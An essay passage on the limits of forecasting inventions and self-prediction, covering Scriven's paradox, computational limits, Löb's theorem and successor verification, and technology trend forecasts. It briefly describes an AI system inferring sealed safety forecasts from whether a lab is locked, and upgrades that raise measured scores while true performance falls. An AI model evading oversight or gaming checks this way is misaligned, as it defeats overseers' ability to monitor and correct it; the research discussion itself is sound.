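A very simple program can do this every time. Suppose a laboratory's computer has to choose between two projects, and someone gives it a forecast of its choice:

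```
read the forecast
if the forecast is "battery":
    work on the antibiotic
otherwise:
    work on the battery
```

Let $P$ be 1 if the forecast is "battery" and 0 if it is "antibiotic", and let $A$ stand for the actual choice in the same way. The program guarantees that $A = 1 - P$. For the forecast to be correct, $P$ must equal $A$. Putting the two together gives

$$P = 1 - P$$

so $P$ would have to be one half, but it can only be 0 or 1. No forecast that anyone gives this program can be right, even though the program is completely deterministic and only a few lines long.

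In Scriven's own version, nobody has to reveal the forecast. The chooser wants to prove the forecaster wrong, has all the forecaster's information, and has time to work out what follows from it. If that information implied that the chooser would pick the battery, the chooser would work this out and pick something else. Scriven concluded that the information must either be partly false or imply no forecast. He noted that this holds for computers as well as people.

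Knowing that the chooser will go against the forecast helps predict the choice only when there are few options. A bystander who knows the forecast can name the choice if there are two projects, but can rule out only one if there are a hundred.

*Laplace's Demon* (2014) describes a 2008 version by David Wolpert that needs no second machine. Someone asks a predicting machine whether its answer to this question will be something other than "yes". The machine is wrong if it answers "yes", and also if it answers "no", because "no" is something other than "yes".

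All of these cases depend on a special arrangement, either a chooser that reverses forecasts or a question about its own answer. Scriven accepted that people who don't wish to defy a forecast can be predictable even when they know what it is. Takács disagrees in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, arguing that defiance is not essential because learning a forecast changes the state of the brain, which can make the forecast out of date. But a change of state need not change the decision. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, a person hears that they will help a neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, sees no good reason not to, and helps. A superintelligence that wanted to know its own choices would have little reason to include a rule that reversed its forecasts.

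### What the contradiction depends on

Philosophers disagree about what Scriven's paradox shows. Rummens and Cuypers trace it to the fact that the forecaster is an embedded predictor, which means that it is part of the world it predicts. Let $U_0$ be the state of the universe at the start, and let $g$ and $h$ be the laws that lead from it to the forecast and to the choice. Then

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0), \qquad P = A$$

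The first two equations already fix both values, and the third requires them to match. With three equations for two unknowns, a solution is not guaranteed. An imaginary observer outside the universe avoids this problem because its forecast $P^*$ has no effect on anything inside. $P^*$ is therefore a third unknown, and $P^* = A$ always has a solution.

On this view, Scriven went too far when he concluded that the information implies no forecast. Suppose the embedded predictor follows the rule "if stuck, print 0". Anyone who knows the rule, including the predictor, can work out that the program will choose 1. But the predictor can't print 1 without changing the choice to 0. In most cases, however, a forecaster's effect on its subject is too small to matter. Someone who calculates Jupiter's orbit exerts a gravitational pull on the planet, but can safely ignore it.

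Ismael similarly describes the forecast as interfering with the event it is about, and adds that nothing inside the universe could know the universe's total state anyway. Because no signal travels faster than light, a forecaster can never know about everything that could affect the outcome. For example, nobody on Earth can know about a solar flare until about eight minutes after it starts. This is a serious obstacle to predicting everything, but a much smaller one to predicting how a well-protected computer will do on a mathematics problem.

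The philosopher Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács summarises and defends, argues from the halting problem instead. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. His proof uses the same reversal as Scriven's paradox. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite. Gijsbers infers that even an observer outside the universe would fail if it used a step-by-step method that something inside the universe could also carry out.

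Turing's proof rules out a general method for telling whether a program will stop, but it is easy to see that many particular programs will. Takács therefore goes much too far in concluding that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. The halting problem also can't explain every case of the paradox. The laboratory program above always stops, and anyone who knows which forecast it will receive can say what it will choose.

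The dispute continues. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst finds the existing solutions inadequate. But Rummens, Cuypers and Ismael agree on the point most useful for forecasting inventions, which is that the problem arises when a forecast can influence what it describes.

### A forecast in a sealed envelope

Keeping a forecast secret prevents the agent it describes from deliberately defying it. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, objects that arguments about self-prediction do not rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob, and that she needs only slightly more computing power than he has. Bob may defy the forecast if Alice tells him what it is, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. She could also give him a cryptographic commitment, a scrambled version of the forecast that he cannot read and she cannot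 change before she releases the key.

Popper's argument doesn't apply here because Alice is predicting Bob rather than herself. The simple form of Scriven's paradox doesn't apply either, because Bob never sees the forecast. Scriven's own version requires Bob to work out Alice's forecast before he chooses, which he can't do if she makes it by simulating him on a faster machine.

A secret forecast is hard to use without revealing it. Scriven pointed out that acting on secret knowledge of an opponent gives the opponent a chance to notice, so it is best to save the knowledge for when a great deal is at stake. For example, if a safety team locks a laboratory whenever it makes a sealed forecast that an AI system will misuse the equipment, the system could soon learn to infer the forecasts from whether the laboratory is locked.

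Alice also needs an accurate copy of Bob. Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether anyone could scan a human brain well enough to predict it without destroying it. A digital system is much easier to copy, but Alice would still need everything Bob will learn while he works, including the results of experiments nobody has done yet.

### Why there is no general shortcut

Alice's small advantage in computing power is enough because simulating a program takes only slightly more work than running it. Computer scientists measure this work by the number of steps a program takes on an input of length $n$. Aaronson notes that a single program can simulate any $n^2$-step program in about $n^{2.0001}$ steps. For an input of a million characters, that is about 0.14 percent more steps, leaving aside fixed overheads.

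It would be much more useful to simulate a program in far fewer steps than it takes itself, but no method can do this for all programs. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. One instance of it is

$$\mathrm{TIME}(n^2) \subsetneq \mathrm{TIME}(n^3)$$

Here $\mathrm{TIME}(n^2)$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in about $n^2$ steps. The symbol between the two sets means that the second contains every problem in the first, and others as well. Some problems therefore need more than $n^2$ steps, no matter how the program is written.

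The proof again uses a program that does the opposite. Call it $D$. It takes the code of any program $M$, of length $n$, and runs $M$ on that same code for up to about $n^3$ steps. If $M$ gives an answer in that time, $D$ gives the opposite answer. If not, $D$ answers "no". Now suppose that a shortcut program $S$ could always find $D$'s answer in about $n^2$ steps, and give $D$ the code of $S$. Then $S$ finishes well within the limit, and $D$ gives the opposite of its answer. So $S$ was wrong about $D$, and no such shortcut exists. (If the code of $S$ is so short that $n^3$ steps are not enough, one can add lines that do nothing until it is long enough.)

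There is also a more intuitive argument that a system can't have a general shortcut for predicting its own output. Suppose it had a forecasting program that could find the result of any computation in half the steps. The program is itself a computation, so the system could forecast its forecast in a quarter of the original steps. Ten rounds of this would reduce a thousand hours of work to about one hour, and thirty rounds would reduce it to a few milliseconds. This is impossible, because some computations need far more steps than a computer can take in a few milliseconds.

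But many computations have shortcuts. Suppose a program computes 7 to the power of a million by repeated multiplication and prints the last digit. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. A million is a multiple of four, so the answer is 1, and nobody has to do the multiplications. The theorem guarantees that some problems have no shortcut, but it doesn't show whether a search for a battery material is one of them. A system might find out only by looking for a shortcut and failing.

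Seth Lloyd argues that a decision-maker generally can't learn its own decision without doing something at least as complex as making it, and he uses this to explain why people feel free. Ismael calls the argument peculiar, because someone with a fast way to predict their decisions could still defy the prediction. That is a good reply if the question is whether people can always defy a forecast. But Lloyd's limit matters more for a system that has no wish to defy its forecasts, because it would benefit greatly from a faster method.

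### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A system that reacts to its forecasts can sometimes account for its reaction. The equation $P = 1 - P$ has no solution when $P$ must be 0 or 1, but it has the solution $P = 1/2$ when $P$ can be any probability.

Suppose a system publishes a probability $p$ that it will invent a better battery this year. The more likely the battery looks, the more effort the system moves to other projects, so that the true probability becomes

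$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p$$

If the system ignores this effect and announces 80 percent, the true probability falls to 40 percent. If it then announces 40 percent, the true probability rises to 60 percent. Further corrections give 50, 55 and 52.5 percent, and the numbers settle at the point where the forecast equals its own result:

$$p = 0.8 - 0.5p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.8}{1.5} \approx 0.53$$

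A system that announces 53 percent is right, even though everyone involved has read the forecast and reacted to it.

The economist Herbert Simon showed that pollsters could in principle publish accurate election forecasts in the same way. The method works whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. If $f(p)$ is the true probability when the forecast is $p$, its graph starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so it must somewhere meet the line where $f(p) = p$. Rummens and Cuypers expect self-referential equations to generally have no solution, which is too pessimistic when forecasts are probabilities and reactions are continuous.

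Scriven objected that real reactions to a forecast can change abruptly. For example, some of a candidate's supporters might switch their votes once the forecast for that candidate passes 50 percent. An inventor could also react abruptly. If the battery has an 80 percent chance of success when the forecast is below 50 percent, and a 30 percent chance otherwise, then no forecast is correct. A correct forecast becomes possible if the system reads its own forecast with a small random error. The chance of success then falls steeply but continuously as the forecast passes 50 percent, and a forecast very close to 50 percent is correct.

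A correct forecast may not be very informative. If the laboratory program read its forecast with this kind of random error, a forecast of 50 percent would be correct but would not help anyone guess which project the program would choose.

There can also be more than one correct forecast. For example, a project might get money only if its forecast is above 50 percent, and have a 70 percent chance of success with the money and a 5 percent chance without it. Forecasts of 70 percent and 5 percent would then both be accurate, and whoever chooses between them would also decide whether the project goes ahead. Ismael's *Author Response to Commentaries* groups election forecasts with programs that defy predictions, because in both cases the outcome is not settled independently of the forecast. Being able to choose between accurate forecasts can help an inventor that wants to control its research.

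### Probabilities for computations nobody has run

The battery example assumed that the system knew the formula for its chance of success. Finding such probabilities is difficult because ordinary probability theory doesn't account for the effort of reasoning. A program's output follows logically from its code and inputs, so an ideal reasoner who knows both should already be certain of the output. A real reasoner who has not run the program needs to assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to its possible outputs.

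*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, proposes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about what programs will output. The method uses an imagined market in these claims. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true, and the share's current price serves as the claim's probability. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program could follow. Prices meet the paper's standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

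If the market kept pricing claims of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents while only a tenth of them turned out to be true, a trader could make money forever by selling shares. The standard rules this out, so the prices must approach 10 cents, unless some fast strategy finds a pattern in the digits. The market can therefore give good probabilities for digits that nobody has calculated yet. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that prices meeting the standard become well calibrated in several senses, and they gave an algorithm that produces such prices.

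The market can also price claims about itself, such as "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". Traders buy when the price is clearly below 50 cents, because the claim is then true, and sell when it is clearly above. The method requires each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, much as the random error smoothed the jump in the battery example. Over time, the price of such claims approaches 50 cents.

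This algorithm is far too slow for an inventor to use. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, with no deadline, so its first thousand probabilities could all be bad. Because the theorem is about infinite sequences of claims, it gives little support to a forecast about one unusual invention. Still, the theory shows that a reasoner can have sensible uncertainty about computations it has not finished, including ones that involve itself.

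A cruder method would be to keep records of past searches. If a system had started a thousand searches that looked alike after the first day, and 300 had succeeded within a month, it could give the next such search a 30 percent chance of succeeding within a month. The less the new search resembles the old ones, the less reliable that estimate is.

### Can a system know how far ahead it can see?

Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that combining Gödel's theorem with chaos leads to a further limit. The paper describes an agent with a reasoner, a predictor and an internal model. Ganguly's main claim is that the reasoner cannot compute the agent's own prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments.

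Because the claim is about arbitrary environments, it rules out only a single method that works for all of them. In a particular environment, the horizon can be easy to calculate from the size of the first error and the rate at which errors grow.

The paper only sketches a proof, and the sketch has gaps. Ganguly says the problem "relates to the halting problem" but does not show how to turn one into the other. Ganguly also argues that because there are infinitely many possible agents, at least one must face a true statement about its own accuracy that it cannot prove. This does not follow, since there are also infinitely many even numbers and none is odd.

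The general claim is still plausible, because most questions about what arbitrary programs will eventually do have no general solution. But Ganguly claims no new results about incompleteness or chaos, and calls the suggestion that these limits explain errors in language models' long chains of reasoning "illustrative rather than empirical". Even without a proof, a superintelligence could estimate how far ahead it can forecast by checking how quickly its past forecasts went wrong, as meteorologists do.

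### The fast copy

The time hierarchy theorem constrains how many steps a computation takes, but a faster computer can run those steps in less time. A system could therefore run a copy of itself on hardware a thousand times faster, and the copy would complete a year of planned research in about nine hours. The copy would produce the same results as the original if it received the inputs the original would have received.

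One difficulty with predicting a system's output by running a fast copy of it is that the copy needs the same inputs the original will receive. The copy could do a year of mathematics quickly, but if the plan includes a six-month battery test, it has to either wait for the result or guess it. If it guesses wrong, it may spend the rest of its simulated year on research that the original would never have done.

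The other difficulty arises when the copy works as intended. If it reports a complete design for a better battery, the system has that design after nine hours. The copy has predicted the invention by inventing it, as MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster did with the wheel. The forecast that the system will invent the battery a year from now also becomes false, because the system has no reason to spend a year looking for something it already has.

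Adding a still faster copy doesn't solve the problem, since one machine has to be the first to find the design. If the system has such fast hardware, it will presumably use it for its real research. The useful forecast would then be of what the fastest copy will invent, and there is no faster copy to produce that forecast.

The system could instead use a simple filter that reports only whether the copy found a working battery, and then erases the design. The system would learn that the battery is feasible without learning how to build it. But until the design was erased, anyone who broke into the copy's memory could steal it, which would be a much more serious risk if the copy had designed a pathogen rather than a battery.

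To avoid creating the design at all, the system would have to stop the copy before it succeeded and estimate the copy's chances from its progress. For example, it could run a hundred copies for one simulated week each, count how many had found a promising class of materials, and compare that number with earlier searches. The resulting probability might be quite inaccurate, but the system could have it before anyone, including a copy, had made the invention.

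## What can be forecast without knowing the design?

A forecaster who does not know the design can still reason from other evidence, such as what an inventor is trying to do and how capable they are, what physical law allows, how fast a technology has been improving, or what somebody has decided to build.

### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

In the 1960s the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, turned him down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, a reference site about AI safety, opens its article *Vingean uncertainty* with this anecdote. An author cannot work out the exact thoughts of a much cleverer character. Vinge's principle is the more general claim that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do in any domain too complicated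 for perfect play.

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were far weaker players than Kasparov, so they could not have known the moves beforehand. But they knew that Deep Blue searched through possible continuations, scored the resulting positions, and picked the move with the best result. They could therefore expect it to play for a win and to play very well. They could be almost certain that it would beat any of them, though not that it would beat Kasparov, who had won 4–2 against an earlier version in 1996.

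In theory, Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its every move by working through the program on paper, as a reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so a person checking one per second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The principle therefore applies to predictors with less computing power or time than the agent they are predicting. It doesn't apply to games as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best move in every position.

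An observer can forecast who will win a chess game without being able to forecast the moves, as a thought experiment in the first Arbital article shows. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5 percent chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas such a move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

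So the observer's confidence comes from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves. Similar knowledge could help forecast inventions. If a superintelligence with a good record on batteries suddenly began to study fungi, an observer should suspect that it had found a promising route, even without knowing what fungi have to do with batteries.

A system can also reason about itself in this way. In *Vingean reflection*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player does not know what it will think of in that minute, or it would not need the extra time. Thinking longer is still worthwhile because the player expects its further thoughts to be aimed at winning.

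### Can a system vouch for its successor?

A system that builds a more capable successor is in much the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that the system cannot check what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter. It has to reason in general terms, for example by showing that the successor will take only actions it has first proved safe.

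Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied this problem using formal logic. Engineers already use formal proofs for software that must not fail, such as autopilots. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 was an obstacle for the MIRI researchers.

Let $T$ be a consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic, and let $\Box X$ mean "$T$ can prove $X$". It would be convenient if $T$ could trust its own proofs, which means accepting

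$$\Box X \rightarrow X$$

for every claim $X$. Löb's theorem says that $T$ can prove this formula only for claims that it can already prove directly. If $T$ accepted the formula for all claims, it could prove anything at all, including falsehoods.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any claim $X$, even "1 = 2", $L$ is the sentence "if $T$ can prove $L$, then $X$".

1. Suppose $T$ can prove $L$. Checking a proof is mechanical, so $T$ can also prove that $L$ is provable. Combining this with what $L$ says, $T$ can prove $X$.
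2. $T$ can follow this reasoning itself. It can therefore prove that if $L$ is provable, $X$ is provable.
3. Now suppose that $T$ trusts its proofs of $X$. It can then prove that if $L$ is provable, $X$ is true.
4. But that is exactly what $L$ says, so $T$ has proved $L$.
5. By step 1, $T$ can prove $X$.

The same difficulty arises when a system builds a successor that uses the same axioms. Suppose the system knows that its successor will start a reactor only after proving that the reactor is safe. To conclude that every reactor the successor starts will be safe, the first system would have to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. Since both systems can prove the same things, the first system would then be trusting all its own proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains that approving one judgement is much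 easier than approving every judgement another agent might make. The first system could check a particular proof line by line if the successor presented it, but it cannot vouch for all the proofs it has not seen.

A system can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this decline, but they have strange side effects. One lets the system prove that the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other, which almost no mathematician believes. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presented two logics that avoid Löb's obstacle. It also showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences.

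Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Soares and Fallenstein report that many related obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several theorems about agents that choose the action with the highest expected value. In the most realistic one, the agent knows that it will use the same decision rule later but not what it will choose, and it sees no advantage in rewriting those later choices.

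That theorem needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one response to one situation, and the agent must either estimate the value of its best future action as well as if it already knew the action, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They suggest that a more realistic theorem could be based on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished computations. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, and that he knew of no one else from the earlier work who was still studying the problem. He published a second paper in 2025, which allows for the chance that any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, but in his *Understanding Trust project update* he calls the paper an incremental improvement.

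Testing each successor before switching to it has limits too. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an automatic check that must accept or reject every proposed upgrade. Using the same trick as the laboratory program that defied its forecasts, they construct an upgrade that performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. So no check that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, even if it makes random choices. A reliable check is possible if it only has to measure performance over a limited time, on a limited list of proposals. But they also show that each upgrade in a series can raise the measured score while true performance falls.

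All this restricts proofs much more than forecasts. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares say that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. A system forecasting whether its successor will make a better battery can settle for a high probability, based on tests and the results of earlier successors. The obstacle is more serious for a promise about every successor, such as that none of them will ever build a certain weapon. If each of a hundred generations has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking the promise, the chance that they all keep it is only about 37 percent.

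### Where the chess analogy fails

Technology differs from chess in that nobody knows all the rules that govern it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. They might not recognise it as a way to cool a room, because it relies on facts about heat and gases that nobody had discovered. The article also discusses how well people in the tenth century could have set an upper limit on what twentieth-century technology would do. They would almost certainly have set it far too low.

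Chess also has a single winning condition, so a forecast that Deep Blue will win covers nearly everything an observer cares about. A forecast that an inventor will succeed covers much less. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues looked for a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable, and soon settled on a chlorofluorocarbon. Someone who knew Midgley's record might well have predicted that he would meet this goal. But the goal did not involve the ozone layer, and the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would damage it.

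A third difference is that a much stronger chess player can almost always win, whereas an inventor's goal may be impossible. An observer therefore needs evidence that a goal is possible before forecasting that a superintelligence will achieve it.

In one respect, technology may be easier to forecast than the analogy suggests. If people found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the machine was for. Many goals require energy, strong materials and computing power. An observer who knew nothing about a superintelligence's goals would therefore have some reason to expect it to invent better batteries, but little reason to expect better umbrellas, which are useful for few goals.

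### What physical law allows

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler used the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of machines that physical law permits but that nobody yet has the tools to build. An exploratory engineer chooses a function and designs a device to perform it, using only well-understood effects. The engineer then calculates how well the device would work, leaves wide margins for error, and drops any part that is too hard to analyse. The design may be clumsy, because it only has to show the least that future technology could do. Later engineers would presumably do the job better and differently, so the result is a forecast of feasibility, even though it contains a design.

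The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something like this for space travel in 1903. He published an equation for how much speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $v_e$ is the exhaust speed, $m_0$ is the rocket's mass with fuel, and $m_1$ is its mass without fuel. The equation follows from conservation of momentum, so it applies to any rocket, whatever the design of its engine.

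Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of one kilometre per second, roughly what gunpowder can produce, a rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much at launch as on arrival. At 4.4 kilometres per second, which hydrogen and oxygen can reach, the ratio is about 8.5. Tsiolkovsky proposed using both in liquid form, and the upper stages of the rockets that took people to the moon burned them. He was right that such an engine was feasible, long before anyone could build the pumps and cooling systems it needed. But his equation did not give a date, and the first satellite reached orbit only in 1957.

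Drexler's best-known use of the method is more controversial. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he argued that molecular machines could build products by guiding individual chemical reactions. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected that the tools would be too bulky and too sticky to control single atoms. Drexler replied that his designs did not work the way Smalley described, and their public exchange in 2003 did not settle the matter. Drexler's forecast was less secure than Tsiolkovsky's, although both relied on known physics. Tsiolkovsky's calculation needed one well-tested law, while Drexler's depended on how surfaces that nobody had made would react, which chemists can calculate only approximately.

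Physical law can also set upper limits on machines nobody has designed. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

$$E \ge kT\ln 2$$

$T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy (a measure of disorder) falls by $k\ln 2$. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat.

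Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer at that temperature using 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, whatever it was made of. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit with a one-bit memory, a tiny glass bead that a laser held in either of two positions. When they erased the bit slowly, the heat released approached Landauer's limit.

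Landauer's bound applies to erasing information rather than to computing in general, and it is lower for colder computers. Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle perform any calculation in reversible steps, which avoid nearly all erasure. Anyone who had treated the bound as the minimum energy for every step of a calculation would have underestimated how efficient future computers could be.

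Forecasts based on exploratory engineering or physical limits depend on known physics being correct. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that the sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years. The best energy source he knew of was the sun's contraction under gravity, though he allowed for "sources now unknown to us". The unknown source turned out to be nuclear fusion, and the sun is about 4.6 billion years old.

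New physics is less likely to overturn a claim that something can be built than a claim that it can't. A new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed the old one, so relativity did not stop Tsiolkovsky's rockets from working. But a new theory can add possibilities, as nuclear physics did by revealing a new energy source for the sun. A superintelligence should therefore usually be more confident that a machine operating within well-tested conditions is feasible than that nothing better is possible. Limits set by the conservation of energy are an exception, since that law has survived every change in physics since Kelvin's time.

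### Forecasts from trends

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have followed similar curves, with different percentages. Wright's law says that if the first unit costs $C_1$, the cost after $x$ units is

$$C(x) = C_1\,x^{-b}$$

If the cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, $b$ is about 0.32. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its starting value.

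After ten doublings, cumulative production is about a thousand times as large. That takes 20 years if it doubles every two years and a century if it doubles every ten. Anyone using Wright's law to forecast when a product will become cheap must therefore also forecast how many people will buy it.

A simpler method, which generalises Moore's law about computer chips, assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. The most careful test of it is *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), by Farmer and Lafond. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Of these, 39 were chemicals, and the rest included transistors, solar panels, milk and DNA sequencing. For each technology, they pretended to be in a past year, calculated the average change in cost over the previous five years, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This gave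 them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

They were testing a forecast of the errors as well as of the costs. In their model, the logarithm of the cost, $y$, changes each year by a steady trend $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

A forecast made $\tau$ years ahead from $m$ past changes can go wrong in two ways. Shocks accumulate along the way, and the forecaster may have misjudged the trend to begin with. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

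$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five past changes, the squared error is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 100 for a 20-year forecast, so the typical error is about nine times as large after 20 years as after one.

The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but their squares were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The shocks seem to have come in runs, with good years tending to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the whole spread of errors quite well. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict.

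Farmer and Lafond then used the model to forecast the future price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10 percent a year since 1980 and was 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Extending the trend gives about 15 cents in 2030. But the model's 95 percent range runs from about 2 cents to more than a dollar, with a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013. Such a forecast is useful for comparing energy sources but a poor basis for a plan that needs panels at exactly 15 cents.

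These trends include the effects of inventions that the forecaster could not have named. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half per year on average in the data, and new sequencing methods were a major reason. Someone who extended the trend would have forecast the effect of those methods without knowing what they were, much as the urn models predict how many novelties will appear but not which ones.

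The test probably makes trend forecasts look more accurate than they would be in real use. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by using each one's full record, including years that a forecaster in the past could not have seen. The 13 technologies they dropped included nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by more than 10% per year. They report that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were also too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Trend forecasting also requires a price history, so it can't predict the first product of a new kind.

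A superintelligence's own work could also break the trends. The records date from when people did the research. If a system did ten years of research in one, forecasts based on calendar years would greatly underestimate its progress. Trends in cumulative production or research effort might last longer, since they do not assume any particular speed. But past data cannot test this directly, and an earlier comparison that Farmer and Lafond cite found Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law about equally accurate.

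### Forecasting what one has decided to build

Moore's law continued for decades partly because the chip industry planned for it to. Chip makers buy lithography machines, chemicals and test equipment from many suppliers, and each supplier has to start work years before anyone needs its product. In the early 1990s US chip companies began publishing a joint roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade and ran until 2016. It set targets up to about 15 years ahead, such as how small the features on a chip should be.

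The roadmap also coloured each target by how much anyone knew about reaching it, with red meaning that nobody knew how to manufacture what it required. Most of the table turned red a few years ahead, and engineers called that point the "red brick wall". The companies were announcing inventions that nobody had made. Announcing them helped bring them about, because each company could invest with some confidence that the others would be ready at the same time.

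A commitment can keep people trying, but it can't ensure that a solution exists or will be cheap. The chip industry missed some of its targets. The 2001 edition projected that chips would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but heat kept most processors below about 4. The industry had hoped to print chips with extreme ultraviolet light by the mid-2000s, but mass production with it began only around 2019. Where the industry did keep to schedule, it paid more and more to do so, as Thorstad's figures on falling research productivity show.

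A superintelligence could probably make firmer commitments than an industry can, because it would not have to coordinate hundreds of companies with different interests. A promise to build a machine can fail because no material has the properties it needs, so a promise not to build one is safer. But the system would have to recognise the machine if its research led to it, and its successors would have to keep the promise too.

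### Can one predict a choice while making it?

A system can easily forecast by commitment once it has decided what to do. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can assign probabilities to its options while still choosing among them. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that it cannot, a view often summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of their arguments is about betting. A standard way to measure someone's confidence that an event will happen is to see which bets they will accept on it. Suppose a system is choosing between a battery project and an antibiotic project, and slightly prefers the battery. Someone offers it a bet that pays a large sum if it chooses the antibiotic. The system can accept the bet and then choose the antibiotic to win. It would do this at almost any odds, so its willingness to bet doesn't measure how likely it had thought that choice was. If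 probabilities are just the odds at which an agent would bet, the system has no probability for its own choice.

The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless. To choose well, the system needs to know how good each project would be. Learning that it is 70 percent likely to choose the battery gives it no reason to choose it.

Other philosophers, including James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek, reject this view. The betting argument may show only that bets are a bad way to measure this belief. A warm thermometer changes the temperature of a drop of water, but the drop still had a temperature before anyone measured it. Probabilities for one's own choices can also be useful for other decisions. If lithium takes a month to arrive and the system thinks it will probably choose the battery, it might order the lithium today and finish deliberating tomorrow.

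The critics seem to have the better case, but the dispute makes little difference to forecasts of distant inventions. Spohn and Levi's arguments concern options the agent is choosing among now. A system that has not started planning next year's research can estimate what it will choose then from its past choices and what it expects to learn. Once it starts deliberating, it could still make a conditional forecast, as Masrani recommends, such as that it will switch to the antibiotic if the next three battery materials fail.

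## How well have people and AI systems foreseen discoveries?

These ways of forecasting are useful only if the forecasts are reasonably accurate, and nobody can check that for a superintelligence yet. But people have published technology forecasts for decades, and researchers have recently begun to test whether AI systems can predict experimental results, world events and their own performance.

### Old forecasts of new technology

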